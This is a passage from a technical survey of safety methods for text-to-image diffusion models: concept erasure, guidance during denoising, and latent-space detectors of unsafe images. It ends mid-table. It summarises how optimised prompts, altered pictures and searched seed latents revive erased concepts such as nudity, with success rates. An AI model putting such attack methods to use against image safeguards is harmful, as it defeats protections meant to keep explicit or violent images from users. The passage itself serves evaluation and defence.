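| DES | Unedited Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 95.8% | 18.3% | 16.6 | 15.4 |

Ahn and Jung also report that learned embeddings succeeded against DES only 5.8% of the time, but this is poor evidence that DES resists them, because their version of the attack was evidently weak. It worked just 35.1% of the time on the unedited model and 6.2% of the time on AdvUnlearn, for which Zhang's team had measured 39.4%.

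### Damage that the usual scores miss

DES seems to improve the model's images as measured by FID, but FID compares whole collections of pictures, so a model can score well while drawing two vases when the prompt asks for three. In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used questions about each picture to check details such as objects, colours and counts. The unedited model scored 76.3, DES 71.6 and AdvUnlearn 63.1. Accuracy under DES fell by 13% for prompts about food.

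Their explanation is that training on the text encoder pushes the embeddings of harmless prompts together. They measured the spread of the embeddings as the average squared distance from their mean,

$$S = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert z_i - \bar z\rVert^2 ,$$

where $z_i$ is the embedding of prompt $i$, $\bar z$ is the mean and $B$ is the number of prompts. The spread fell to 80% of its original value under DES and to 72% under AdvUnlearn. If the embeddings for "two dogs" and "three dogs" each move only slightly, but towards each other, a loss that checks them one at a time will barely register the change. The image network will still find them harder to tell apart.

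Methods that shrank the spread more also lost more accuracy, but this is only a correlation. Yousaf and colleagues found stronger evidence that the shrinkage causes the loss when they added two terms to DES that preserve the spread and the similarities between neighbouring prompts. The score rose to 75.4, with an average attack success rate of 1.2%, compared with 67.6% for the unedited model. Much of the damage was therefore unnecessary for resisting hostile prompts.

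### Searching over noise

In their November 2026 paper on one-step models, Komaei Koma and colleagues moved the inner search from the prompt to the seed latent. The prompt stays fixed while the search adjusts this starting noise so that several scoring networks rate the picture as a better match for the prompt. A penalty keeps the noise close to what the software would normally sample. The outer step then applies an existing erasure method's loss, using the noise from the search instead of random noise.

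The team added this training to five erasure methods on SD-Turbo and tested 200 explicit prompts with 20 random seeds each. The table shows three of the methods. The detector score is the average probability a detector gave that an image was explicit, after a separate search for bad noise. Unedited SD-Turbo has an FID of 24.1.

| Method | Pictures with the concept, standard | Pictures with the concept, noise-trained | Detector score after search, standard | Detector score after search, noise-trained | FID, standard | FID, noise-trained |
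|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receler | 16.9% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 0.05 | 24.9 | 25.7 |
| ACE | 14.0% | 5.2% | 0.43 | 0.16 | 23.7 | 24.9 |
| ESD | 20.0% | 8.6% | 0.61 | 0.26 | 24.8 | 25.6 |

Receler improved most. Despite its own training against hostile prompts, it had been almost as vulnerable as ESD to starting noise that brings back the erased concept. Human raters confirmed the improvement, finding nudity in 18.1% of the standard version's pictures and 1.15% of the noise-trained version's. Most of the gain came from the search. When the team instead trained Receler on the highest-scoring of 16 random seeds, the concept still appeared in 14.4% of pictures.

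On the larger SDXL-Turbo, the rate for Receler fell from 15.9% to 3.2% and the rate for ESD from 23.7% to 14.2%, with almost no change in FID. However, erasing a painting style can damage other styles in ways that FID doesn't detect. For Receler on SD-Turbo, recognition of the erased style fell from 19.2% to 6.4%, but recognition of the other nine styles also fell, from 58.6% to 55.2%. The unedited model scored 87.1% on those nine styles, so standard Receler had already caused most of the total decline.

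The test on searched noise was less demanding than it looks because it used the same search as the training. That search also stayed near its starting point, moving a seed latent by less than 30 units over its full run, whereas two independent random seeds are about 181 units apart. Latents recovered by inverting a picture may lie well outside the region the search covered. Komaei Koma and colleagues did not test the noise-trained models against hostile prompts, and they left models with many denoising steps to future work.

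### Choosing which parts to retrain

CeFlune, Li and colleagues' method, borrows from brain imaging instead of searching for hostile inputs. Brain-imaging researchers find the regions involved in a task by comparing activity during the task with activity at rest. For an image generator, the "task" is a prompt such as "church" and "rest" is an empty prompt. CeFlune records how strongly each linear module, a block that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, responds throughout generation. It then selects the modules whose responses to the two prompts are not significantly correlated.

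For the concept of churches in Stable Diffusion v1.4, CeFlune selects six modules. It then retrains only those modules to steer away from the concept, as ESD does, while preserving the parts of the noise prediction unrelated to it. Another loss pulls each module's response to the prompt towards that module's baseline.

Without an attack, the share of pictures showing the erased concept fell from 85.8% to 3.2%, averaged over six concepts. On Stable Diffusion 3, a newer transformer-based model, it fell from 68.6% to 3.2%. The average score for how well ordinary pictures match their prompts fell from 25.8 to 24.6 on v1.4 and from 25.4 to 24.8 on version 3. One bad failure lowered the v1.4 average: the score was 19.6 after parachutes were removed, but stayed above 25 for the other five concepts.

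CeFlune's resistance depends partly on which modules it retrains. A search over the seed latent revived the concept 43.5% of the time when the team retrained the selected modules, compared with 88.6% when it retrained the same number of random ones. Resistance also depends on the loss term that pushes predictions away from the concept's direction. Without that term, the search revived the concept 95.6% of the time even with the selected modules, more often than with random ones. The comparison with the brain therefore explains which modules CeFlune retrains, but much of its resistance comes from how it retrains them.

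### Protection on one side only

Li and colleagues also tested several erasure methods against more than one kind of attack. The table gives averages over the same six concepts in Stable Diffusion v1.4. All three attacks require white-box access.

| Method | Plain prompt | Optimised prompt | Altered input picture | Optimised seed latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.0% | 58.1% | 85.6% | 94.2% |
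| AdvUnlearn | 6.5% | 25.7% | 62.1% | 57.5% |
| STEREO | 3.7% | 24.8% | 50.2% | 59.6% |
| CeFlune | 3.2% | 26.6% | 45.0% | 43.5% |

Training against adversarial text gave some protection against adversarial latents, since AdvUnlearn and STEREO did much better than ESD in the last column, though both still failed more than half the time. CeFlune did better than either in that column but not against optimised prompts, so resistance to one kind of input is a poor predictor of resistance to the other.

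The columns are harder to compare because the attacks had different advantages. The search over the seed latent started from inverted pictures of the concept and kept the best of 30 images per prompt. With a random start, its success rate against ESD fell from 95% to 61%, so the inverted pictures explain only part of the result. The detection criteria were also lenient. A bare foot or armpit counted as nudity, and a painting style counted if the right artist was among a classifier's top ten predictions.

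Other teams have tested three of the text-side methods with latent-space attacks. Besides Li's team, Xiang and colleagues tested AdvUnlearn and STEREO, Lu and colleagues tested STEREO, and Weng and colleagues tested Receler. Erased concepts returned under all three methods. The 43.5% for CeFlune, by contrast, comes from the team that designed both the attack and the defence.

Li's comparison did not include RACE or DES. The attacks in the RACE paper all change the text, but Ahn and Jung tested DES with an image-editing model. A white-box attack succeeded 26.2% of the time when it altered both the input picture and the prompt, and 18.0% when it altered only the prompt. The success rate for the unedited model was 60.7%. About 13% of the altered pictures triggered the detector before the model edited them.

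The design of these methods gives reason to expect problems with attacks through the latent. AdvUnlearn and DES change only the text encoder and leave the U-Net, which turns noise into a picture, unchanged. If someone supplies a latent that already leads towards a church and leaves the prompt empty, either method can do little to prevent the image. RACE and STEREO change the U-Net, but they train it on inputs that describe the concept in text.

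Keeping the edit in the text encoder can help erasure withstand fine-tuning. Li and colleagues tried to restore Van Gogh's style by training small modules added to the U-Net's attention layers. After 100 steps the style appeared in every picture from CeFlune, but in only 27.5% of those from AdvUnlearn, probably because the edited text encoder was still in place. Zhang and colleagues presented that encoder as a part developers can plug into other models without retraining, but anyone who holds the weights can just as easily put the original encoder back.

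## Steering away from unsafe content during generation

Controls that act during denoising are better placed than an edited text encoder to correct a latent that already leads towards a church, because they can read the partly finished latent and adjust it at each step, whether the church came from the prompt or the starting noise. They leave the weights unchanged, so a developer can make them stricter or laxer without retraining, but anyone running a downloaded model can also leave them out.

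### Safe Latent Diffusion

Ordinary guidance compares a prediction made with the prompt to one made without it, and pushes each step further towards the prompt. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, added a third prediction, based on a short text that lists unwanted content. Their method, SLD, subtracts part of the direction that leads towards this content:

$$\bar\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{no prompt}} + s\,\big[(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{no prompt}}) - \mu\,(\epsilon_{\text{unsafe}} - \epsilon_{\text{no prompt}})\big].$$

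Here $s$ is the guidance strength and $\mu$ is the safety weight. Suppose a developer wants to keep churches out of pictures of villages, and each prediction has only two numbers. The prediction without a prompt is (0, 0), the prediction with the prompt is (1, 0.6), and the direction towards churches is (0, 1). At $s = 2$, ordinary guidance takes a step of (2, 1.2). With $\mu = 0.5$, SLD subtracts (0, 0.5) from the prompt's direction, which leaves (1, 0.1), so the step becomes (2, 0.2). The first number, which might control the rest of the village, is still 2.

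In practice SLD sets the weight separately for each number in the latent:

$$\mu_i = \begin{cases}\min\!\big(1,\; k\,|\epsilon_{\text{prompt},i}-\epsilon_{\text{unsafe},i}|\big) & \text{if } \epsilon_{\text{prompt},i}-\epsilon_{\text{unsafe},i} < \lambda,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

At the medium setting, $\lambda$ is 0.01 and $k$ is 1,000. In the village example, the first difference is 1 − 0 = 1, so the correction stays off. The second is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so it switches on. The product 1,000 × 0.4 is above the cap, so the weight is 1 and the second number of the step becomes 2 × (0.6 − 1) = −0.8. SLD now moves away from churches instead of approaching them more slowly. With $k$ this large, a difference of 0.001 is enough to reach the cap, so the correction is almost always either off or at full weight.

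The rule treats positive and negative numbers differently. If the prediction were −1 for churches and −0.6 for the prompt, the prompt would lead just as far towards churches, but the difference would be +0.4, so the correction would stay off. The maximum setting raises $\lambda$ to 1, which switches the correction on for most numbers.

The weak, medium and strong settings leave the first 15, 10 and 7 of about 50 steps uncorrected so that the composition can form. The maximum setting corrects from the start. All but the weak setting also add momentum, which carries part of each correction over to later steps and helps remove content that fills much of the picture.

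To test SLD, Schramowski and colleagues collected I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion. The prompts cover seven kinds of content, including violence, hate and sexual images. Only 1.5% were rated toxic based on their wording, so a filter for offensive words would have missed nearly all of them. The team generated ten images per prompt and used two automatic classifiers to flag inappropriate ones.

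| Setting | Pictures flagged | FID on ordinary prompts | Quality rated at least as good as without SLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 39% | 14.4 | – |
| Weak | 29% | 15.8 | 63.7% |
| Medium | 19% | 16.9 | 62.4% |
| Strong | 13% | 18.3 | 63.1% |
| Maximum | 9% | 18.8 | 63.6% |

With a negative prompt, which replaces the model's unprompted prediction with its prediction for unwanted content, the classifier flagged 18% of images. The true rates are probably lower in every row, since the team estimated that the classifier's false-positive rate was roughly equal to the rate in the bottom row.

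On ordinary prompts, FID rose steadily with the strength of the correction. Schramowski and colleagues concluded from the ratings that users slightly preferred SLD's pictures, but the last column counts ties in SLD's favour, so it doesn't show a preference. More than a third of the ratings favoured the uncorrected picture.

SLD relies on the model's own knowledge of what to avoid, so the team advised against removing all inappropriate pictures from the training data. Yet SLD worked even better on Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered sexual images out of its training data, perhaps because the text encoder's training data had not been filtered in the same way. The team also urged anyone using SLD to disclose which content it suppresses, since the same technique could be used for censorship.

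### Learned directions

SLD uses a text description of unwanted content, but a developer can instead learn a direction for that content inside the network. *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2023) learns such directions in h-space without labelled pictures or an outside classifier.

To learn a direction for smiles, the software generates portraits from the prompt "a smiling face" and adds noise to them. The frozen model then predicts this noise from the prompt "a face". The prompt no longer mentions the smile, so a trainable vector $c$, added to the h-space activations, has to supply the missing information:

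$$c^* = \arg\min_c \sum \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\ \text{“a face”},\ c)\rVert^2 .$$

For safety, the team learned a vector for the opposite of an unwanted concept. They generated training images from an ordinary prompt combined with a negative prompt that kept the concept out, then trained the vector to have the same effect without the negative prompt. This worked better than learning a vector for the unwanted concept and subtracting it. During generation, the software adds the opposite-concept vector $c$ at every step, $h' = h + c$.

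The method has no signal for when to act, so it steers every picture equally, and steering strong enough to correct an unsafe picture may spoil a harmless one. Facchiano, Lenssen and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Fields*, measured this trade-off on FLUX.1. Because FLUX.1 has no h-space, they added fixed vectors at two of its transformer layers. On 79 prompts written to provoke nudity, a detector found nudity in 70.7% of the pictures without steering, 69.9% with the mildest vector and 41.8% with the strongest. On harmless prompts, at the layer where steering worked best, the FID between steered and unsteered pictures rose from 35.7 at the mildest setting to 40.6 at the strongest.

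A learned direction can also act on the prompt. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions*, learned a vector $d$ that moves a text embedding towards a region with safe meanings. They first tried subtracting the embedding of one prompt from that of another that differed in a single attribute. This changed the attribute, but much else in the picture as well. They then trained the vector on the model's noise predictions:

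$$d^* = \arg\min_d \sum \big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, p+d) - \big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t) - w\,(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,u)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t))\big]\big\rVert^2 .$$

Here $p$ is the embedding of a neutral prompt such as "a person", $u$ is the unwanted concept and $w$ sets the strength. The target in square brackets has the same form as ESD's, but this method changes only the vector instead of the network's weights, as ESD does. Training starts from a low-rank vector, one with few free parameters, to limit the effect on unrelated meanings.

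The 2025 paper criticises the h-space method for needing many training pictures and for a training loss that may add background noise. It also calls SLD's direct interference with denoising hard to control. But a shift in the text embedding doesn't depend on the latent, so it cannot grow stronger if a church is already forming from the starting noise.

Sparse autoencoders offer a more selective correction. SAeUron uses one to find the features that respond mainly to the unwanted concept, then scales them down or reverses them before the network continues. For example, if the direction for churches is (1, 0.5) and the direction for sky is (0, 1), then 2 units of church and 3 of sky give activations of (2, 4). Removing the church feature leaves (0, 3). A picture with no church has no church feature to remove, so it stays the same, whereas a fixed vector would have changed it.

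The approach depends on how well a few features capture the concept. In their audit, Shi and colleagues recovered objects far more often than painting styles. Styles may therefore also be harder to suppress this way, though they didn't test that.

### Replacing part of the latent with noise

An inverted latent contains a faint copy of the original picture, which the erased models in *M-ErasureBench* restored more than 90% of the time when the prompt was empty. IRECE, the remedy that Weng and colleagues proposed, removes the part of the latent that contains the object. About a fifth of the way through generation, the software looks up where cross-attention links the latent to the erased word. It adds up the attention maps from all layers and marks every position above a threshold with $M = 1$. It then replaces the marked positions with fresh noise $\xi$:

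$$x_t^* = (1-M)\odot x_t + M\odot \xi .$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes position-by-position multiplication. The erased model finishes the picture from the altered latent. If the mask covers a church, the model must fill the gap using the street and sky around it. IRECE therefore supplements an erased model rather than replacing it.

Weng and colleagues tested it on the same ten everyday objects as before, with an empty prompt. The table shows how often a detector found the erased object.

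| Erased model | Inverted on the erased model | Same, with IRECE | Inverted on unedited Stable Diffusion | Same, with IRECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92.9% | 35.1% | 57.3% | 29.0% |
| Receler | 94.4% | 42.2% | 79.0% | 37.9% |
| UCE | 94.9% | 54.5% | 95.2% | 54.7% |

UCE benefits least, probably because an empty prompt doesn't trigger its edit and the model can draw the object again in the gap. Results also vary by object. With ESD and inversion on the erased model, the rate for trucks fell from 90.7% to 9.3%, but the rate for cars fell only from 98.0% to 62.7%. When the prompt named the object, IRECE helped ESD much less, lowering the average rate by about 12 percentage points.

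Adding noise too early disrupts the whole composition, while adding it too late leaves too few steps to blend in the new content. A low threshold removes neighbouring objects, and a high one leaves traces of the target. Weng and colleagues showed examples in which the surroundings stayed largely intact, but they gave no figures for harmless prompts. An attention map can highlight a region even when the target object is absent, so a false match could damage part of a harmless image.

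IRECE's tests start from latents chosen to contain the unwanted object. The tests of SLD and the three autumn 2026 methods described next use unsafe or hostile prompts with ordinary random noise, so good results don't show how well those methods would resist a chosen seed latent.

### A classifier that decides when and where

Kil, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ASCG*, used a small classifier to read the latent during generation. Adaptive Spatial Classifier Guidance first asks the classifier how strongly the partly denoised latent suggests the unwanted concept. If the score passes a threshold, the method traces which positions contributed most to it and marks them in a mask. It then changes the noise prediction:

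$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\big(m \odot g\big).$$

The gradient $g$ points towards latents that the classifier scores as safe. The weight $m$ is large inside the mask and small outside it. In a village scene with an unwanted church, most of the correction would fall on the church and little on the houses.

The team erased nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and tested it on three sets of hostile prompts. A vision-language model classified each picture as safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe, or no longer relevant to the prompt. The table gives results for the largest set, which has 1,000 prompts. The last column gives the FID between pictures generated from harmless prompts with and without the protection.

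| Method | Safe | Partly unsafe | Fully unsafe | Not relevant | FID on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 8.2% | 14.6% | 76.8% | 0.4% | – |
| SLD, maximum | 27.8% | 21.2% | 46.1% | 4.9% | 18.5 |
| ASCG | 16.2% | 42.8% | 40.7% | 0.3% | 10.0 |
| SAFREE | 54.8% | 20.7% | 20.2% | 4.3% | 9.0 |
| SAFREE with ASCG | 58.1% | 21.8% | 16.8% | 3.3% | 12.3 |

Kil and colleagues count both "safe" and "partly unsafe" pictures as successes, which gives ASCG 59.0% and SLD 49.0%. If only safe pictures counted, SLD would lead, 27.8% to 16.2%. ASCG tends to tone down the content while keeping the scene, which is useful only to a developer who tolerates partial nudity. SAFREE did better than ASCG on this set under either standard. On a smaller set of 79 prompts, ASCG had the higher combined rate, 83.5% against 77.2%, but again produced fewer fully safe pictures.

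The mask and the gate, which decides when to apply the correction, worked best together. The combined rate on the smaller set was 64.6% with neither, 67.1% with the gate alone, 74.7% with the mask alone, and 83.5% with both. The gate is not very selective, because it opens when the score, scaled from 0 to 1 relative to the training data, is above 0.1. Only unusually low scores keep the correction off.

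On harmless prompts, images generated with ASCG matched the text slightly less well than those from the unprotected model, scoring 0.262 against 0.267. Combining ASCG with SAFREE moved harmless images further from the originals than either method did alone.

### Recalculating the direction at every step

Facchiano and colleagues' own method replaces the fixed vector with a direction that the model recalculates from the current latent. It works on flow-matching models such as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, which predict a velocity, the direction in which the latent should move next. At each step the model makes three such predictions: one from the user's prompt, one from a concept to approach and one from a concept to avoid. The steered velocity is

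$$v^* = \frac{v_{\text{prompt}} + \mu\,v_{\text{approach}} - \lambda\,v_{\text{avoid}}}{1+\mu-\lambda}.$$

This formula minimises a sum of squared distances, favouring a result close to the first two velocities and far from the third. In Facchiano and colleagues' main tests, $\mu$ and $\lambda$ were equal, so the denominator was 1 and it reduced to $v^* = v_{\text{prompt}} + \mu\,(v_{\text{approach}} - v_{\text{avoid}})$.

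Suppose the goal is to turn a church into a barn, and the model predicts a velocity of (1, 0.6) for the prompt, (0.2, 0) for barns and (0.2, 1) for churches. With both weights at 0.3, the correction lowers the second number by 0.3, which gives (1, 0.3). The first number doesn't change because it is the same for barns and churches. At the next step, all three predictions will be different, and so will the correction.

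Steering Fields compares predictions for different texts, so unlike SLD, it doesn't need a separate prediction without a prompt, which some versions of FLUX lack. For nudity, it averages the embeddings of 50 descriptions of unclothed people and 50 matching descriptions of clothed people. The table shows how often a detector found nudity in images FLUX.1 generated from two sets of hostile prompts. EraseAnything is an erasure method designed for flow-matching models.

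| Method | 79 prompts | 151 prompts | FID on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 70.7% | 55.7% | 0 |
| UCE | 72.3% | 56.1% | 38.3 |
| ESD | 41.9% | 31.0% | 47.6 |
| EraseAnything | 63.0% | 38.9% | 28.5 |
| Steering Fields | 37.3% | 24.4% | 34.2 |

Steering Fields had lower rates than ESD on both sets and changed harmless pictures less. It also did better than the strongest fixed vector on both measures. The fixed vector was still improving at the highest strength tested, so a stronger one might have matched Steering Fields on safety, while changing harmless pictures even more. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the rates fell from 47.3% to 29.0% and from 44.3% to 23.4%.

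For 1,000 harmless prompts, the pictures matched the text as well as before on both models. The FID shows that they were nevertheless different pictures, which is unsurprising because the method has no gate and acts on every prompt. (FID runs high with so few pictures, so these values can't be compared with those for ASCG.)

Violence was harder to remove without side effects. On two sets of violent prompts, the rate of unsafe pictures fell from 80% to 55% and from 65% to 34%, the best results in the comparison. But the text-match score on harmless prompts fell from 0.31 to 0.28, and the FID was 48.8, higher than for any erasure method tested.

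Facchiano and colleagues also report that prompts suggesting intimacy without naming nudity led to only partial suppression. The weights need tuning by hand for each use, and finding good ones took more than 80,000 pictures. The extra predictions also make every picture slower to generate.

### Deciding how strongly to correct

In SLD, one description of unsafe content determines what to avoid, whether the picture contains it, how to correct it and how long to continue. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) separates these decisions. The method, DSC, extends an existing safeguard such as SLD or SAFREE.

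When used with SLD, the method takes as its signal the differences between the model's predictions for the prompt, for no prompt and for unsafe content. From these it estimates how well a possible correction matches the unsafe evidence and how much it overlaps with the harmless part of the prompt. It then applies the full correction, applies a milder one that protects the harmless part, or adds nothing and leaves the step to the original safeguard.

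The milder correction is

$$\tilde u = v - \gamma\,\frac{\langle v,h\rangle}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\,h ,$$

where $v$ is the full correction, $h$ is the direction to preserve and $\gamma$ grows with the overlap between them. Suppose $v$ is (0.28, 0.96) and $h$ is (1, 0). The overlap is 0.28, half of the permitted maximum of 0.56, so $\gamma$ is 0.5. DSC removes half of the shared part, leaving (0.14, 0.96). The principle is the same as removing the effect on age from a GAN's smile direction. If the overlap exceeds 0.56, DSC rejects the correction. In the most entangled cases, the picture therefore has only the original safeguard's protection. DSC also reduces its correction over roughly the last quarter of the steps.

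The table shows attack success rates for nudity on Stable Diffusion v1.4, measured by NudeNet. The last two columns are for harmless prompts, and a higher text match is better.

| Safeguard | 79 prompts | 116 prompts | 1,000 prompts | FID | Text match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% | 25.0 | 31.38 |
| SLD | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% | 36.5 | 29.28 |
| SLD with DSC | 8.9% | 6.0% | 16.9% | 32.7 | 28.65 |
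| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% | 25.3 | 30.98 |
| SAFREE with DSC | 2.5% | 13.7% | 16.7% | 21.0 | 30.36 |

SLD did far worse here than on I2P because these prompts were designed to get past safeguards. Adding DSC made a large difference on all three sets. To check the NudeNet detector, five doctoral students labelled every picture from the largest set without knowing which method had made it. They judged 15.3% unsafe for SLD with DSC and 13.1% for SAFREE with DSC, slightly below NudeNet's figures.

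The gain was smaller across seven broader kinds of unsafe content. Adding DSC to SAFREE lowered the rate of unsafe content from 15.3% to 8.8% by the automatic classifier's labels, but from 13.0% to 10.7% by human ratings. Adding it to SLD lowered the human-rated figure from 18.3% to 11.9%.

On harmless prompts, DSC improved FID but slightly lowered the text match for both safeguards. SAFREE with DSC had a better FID than the unprotected model, but FID can fail to reflect individual pictures that drift from their prompts. DSC added about 0.16 seconds to SAFREE's five seconds per picture.

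All five stages of the method seem to contribute, since replacing any one of them with SAFREE's default behaviour raised attack success on the largest set from 16.7% to between 39% and 49%.

### Is one direction enough for a broad concept?

SLD's default text combines hate, nudity, blood, theft and many other concepts in one description. Even "sexual content" covers nudity, sexual acts and suggestive poses, which look different and may need different corrections. A single average direction could be too weak for some of these and too strong for others.

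*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, by Kil and others from the ASCG team, presents a method designed to address this objection. It divides each broad concept into smaller groups and pairs each group with a safe alternative. When the prompt's direction is close enough to the unwanted concept, the method assigns each part of the latent to a group and steers it towards that group's alternative.

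The team also ran the method with all the groups averaged into one, to test whether separate groups matter. They used 60 I2P prompts for each of seven kinds of content and counted safe and partly unsafe pictures as successes. Separate groups raised the average success rate from 67.6% to 73.6%. The gain was 11.6 percentage points for self-harm, 10.0 for illegal activity and only 3.3 for violence. Both versions succeeded 98.3% of the time for sexual content.

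The objection therefore seems right about categories with many different forms, but these results don't support it for sexual content. However, at 98.3%, only one prompt in 60 failed, which leaves almost no room for improvement, and harder prompts might show a difference. The averaged version also kept the rest of the method, including how it determines when and where to intervene, so its success doesn't show that a single direction would work if applied everywhere.

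The scores are more reliable for sexual content, where the vision-language judge's labels matched people's 93.0% of the time, than for harassment, where they matched only 70.0% of the time. Separate groups also require a developer to choose examples and calibrate the method for each new concept. However, suppressing all seven concepts at once lowered the method's average success only from 73.6% to 73.1%, while SAFREE's fell from 54.5% to 41.9%.

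### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Suppressing violence can spoil images that contain none, because red can resemble blood and a kitchen knife can resemble a weapon. *Safety Without Semantic Disruptions* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from SafeCLIP, a text encoder edited to avoid unsafe content. When asked for a chef slicing meat, a model with this encoder replaced both the knife and the meat. When given a harmless prompt involving the colour red, it produced a dog instead of a boy.

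The team also tested everyday phrases that lie close to unsafe concepts, such as "gut-wrenching laughter". Editing moved the embeddings of such phrases up to 32% closer to that of an empty prompt, which suggests that the phrases lost some of their meaning.

These examples come from an edited model. Guidance leaves the original embeddings and weights intact, but it can cause similar damage during generation. In the I2P tests of example-based guidance, SLD at its maximum setting had a success rate of 5.0% for self-harm prompts, compared with 43.3% for the unprotected model. The measure counts pictures that no longer match the prompt as failures, so SLD may have destroyed the scenes instead of making them safe.

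Correcting only when necessary reduces the problem. When example-based guidance ran without its gate and corrected every step, its text-match score fell from 0.255 to 0.240 and its average success from 73.6% to 63.8%. Excessive correction can therefore make a safeguard less effective as well as more damaging. However, a gate depends on an accurate signal, and a red coat could set off a detector for blood. The harmless prompts used in most of these tests would rarely reveal such errors, because few of them come close to unsafe content. Phrases like those of Vice and colleagues make a more demanding test.

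Their own alternative generates from two prompts at once, the original and a safe description, starting from the same noise. It combines the two latents in a weighted sum, which keeps the general scene while moving away from the unwanted content, and a developer can adjust the weights. The method first has to recognise an unsafe prompt and choose the right safe description. In the guidance experiments, the team took the category from the dataset's labels so that classifier errors wouldn't affect the results. The team's detectors identified the correct category at most 78% of the time, so in real use at least a fifth of unsafe prompts could get a safe description meant for a different category.

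## Detecting unsafe content before the image is finished

Detecting that an image is becoming unsafe and stopping generation is simpler than guidance, which has to change the unsafe content without spoiling the rest of the image. ASCG already uses a small classifier on the latent to determine where to steer, and a similar score can determine whether to continue generating.

### From a noisy latent to a decision

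At a chosen denoising step, the software uses the current noisy latent to estimate the final clean one. A classifier scores this estimate for unsafe content. If the score is too high, the software stops generating the image. Otherwise, denoising continues.

The estimate takes almost no extra computation because the generator has already made the prediction it needs. In DDIM, the estimate is $\hat x_0$, which the sampler calculates at every step anyway. In a flow-matching model, which predicts the direction $v$ from the clean latent to the noise, it is

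$$\hat x_0 = x_t - t\,v .$$

Suppose a number in the clean latent is 1 and its noise is 0.5, so the correct $v$ is −0.5. At $t = 0.8$ the noisy value is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the network predicts −0.25 instead, the estimate is 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.8, which is 0.2 too low. At $t = 0.2$ the noisy value is 0.9, and the same wrong prediction gives an estimate of 0.95. The estimate therefore improves as the noise fades, even if the network's predictions are no more accurate.

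Recognisable content can appear in the estimate quite early. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a September report from the Chinese company Alibaba, shows a nine-step generation in which the scene is already visible in the estimate by the third or fourth step, while the latent still looks noisy. Liu, Zhang and Long (2025), in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, gave Stable Diffusion a prompt for a bloody scene during the first step only, then switched to a harmless one about a dog. The finished picture still contained blood. This is only one example, but it helps explain why their detector can work using the U-Net's features from within about the first ten steps. They report accuracy comparable to that of filters for finished images.

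### Why image classifiers don't work on latents

An ordinary image classifier takes an image with three colour channels and hundreds of pixels on each side. A latent has different channels and a much lower resolution, and its numbers represent compressed features instead of brightness. Latents also differ in shape and typical values between generators, so a detector built for one generator can't simply be applied to another.

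Decoding a latent into a picture puts it in a format that an image classifier can process, but the picture is still noisy. In *FlowGuard*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) decoded latents from step 20 of 50 and ran a standard classifier for unsafe images on the results. It flagged every picture, so its accuracy was close to chance.

FlowGuard uses a simple linear decoder for each generator, which learns to produce a rough 128 × 128 picture from only about 100 examples. A filter then removes fine detail, including much of the noise, and one shared classifier checks the result for unsafe content. Training for this classifier began with nearly finished pictures and gradually added noisier ones. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe pictures caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.86 to 0.90 on the five generators used in training and 0.74 to 0.88 on four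 others.

F1 can make a poor detector look good when about half the test pictures are unsafe. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, FlowGuard had an F1 of 0.74, while a classifier that flagged everything had 0.73. But FlowGuard classified about 80% of those pictures correctly, compared with about 58% for the other classifier.

InGuard adapts the classifier to the latents instead. Its team started with a network trained on ordinary photographs and replaced the first layer with one that accepts the latent's channels. They then ran photographs through the generator's own encoder to get latents. A frozen copy of the original network looked at each photograph, while the new network looked at the matching latent and learned to produce the same features:

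$$\ell = \big(1-\cos(f_s,f_t)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\big(1-\cos(f_s^{(k)},f_t^{(k)})\big).$$

Here $f_s$ and $f_t$ are the final features of the new and frozen networks, the terms in the sum compare features at four intermediate stages, and $\lambda$ weights these terms. This further pretraining needs no safety labels. It also takes little compute, since encoding a photograph is 48 to 139 times faster than generating a picture.

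A latent estimated halfway through generation still differs from an encoded photograph, so the team finished by training the network on labelled estimates from the generator itself. The extra pretraining raised F1 by 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the generator, when there were 5,000 labelled examples, but by at most 1 point when there were 50,000. The method therefore mainly reduces the amount of labelling needed, which matters because every new generator needs its own detector.

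### Deciding early or late

Early stopping is most attractive for video, which takes much longer to generate than a still image. Pang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation*, tested it on three video models, one of which, MagicTime, took about 85 seconds per clip. Their method, Latent Variable Defense (LVD), decodes the clean estimate at each step and passes it to a video classifier trained for that step. The classifier votes 1 for unsafe or 0 for safe, and LVD stops the video if

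$$\sum_{j=1}^{\eta} s_j \ge \lambda\,\eta ,$$

where $s_j$ is the vote at step $j$, $\eta$ is the number of steps checked and $\lambda$ is the share of votes required. With five steps and $\lambda = 0.6$, three votes are enough. With $\lambda = 1$, all five classifiers must agree.

The table shows results for two of the models, each tested on equal numbers of safe and unsafe videos.

| Steps checked, of 50 | Votes required | MagicTime, unsafe caught | MagicTime, safe passed | VideoCrafter, unsafe caught | VideoCrafter, safe passed |
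|---|---|---|---|---|---|
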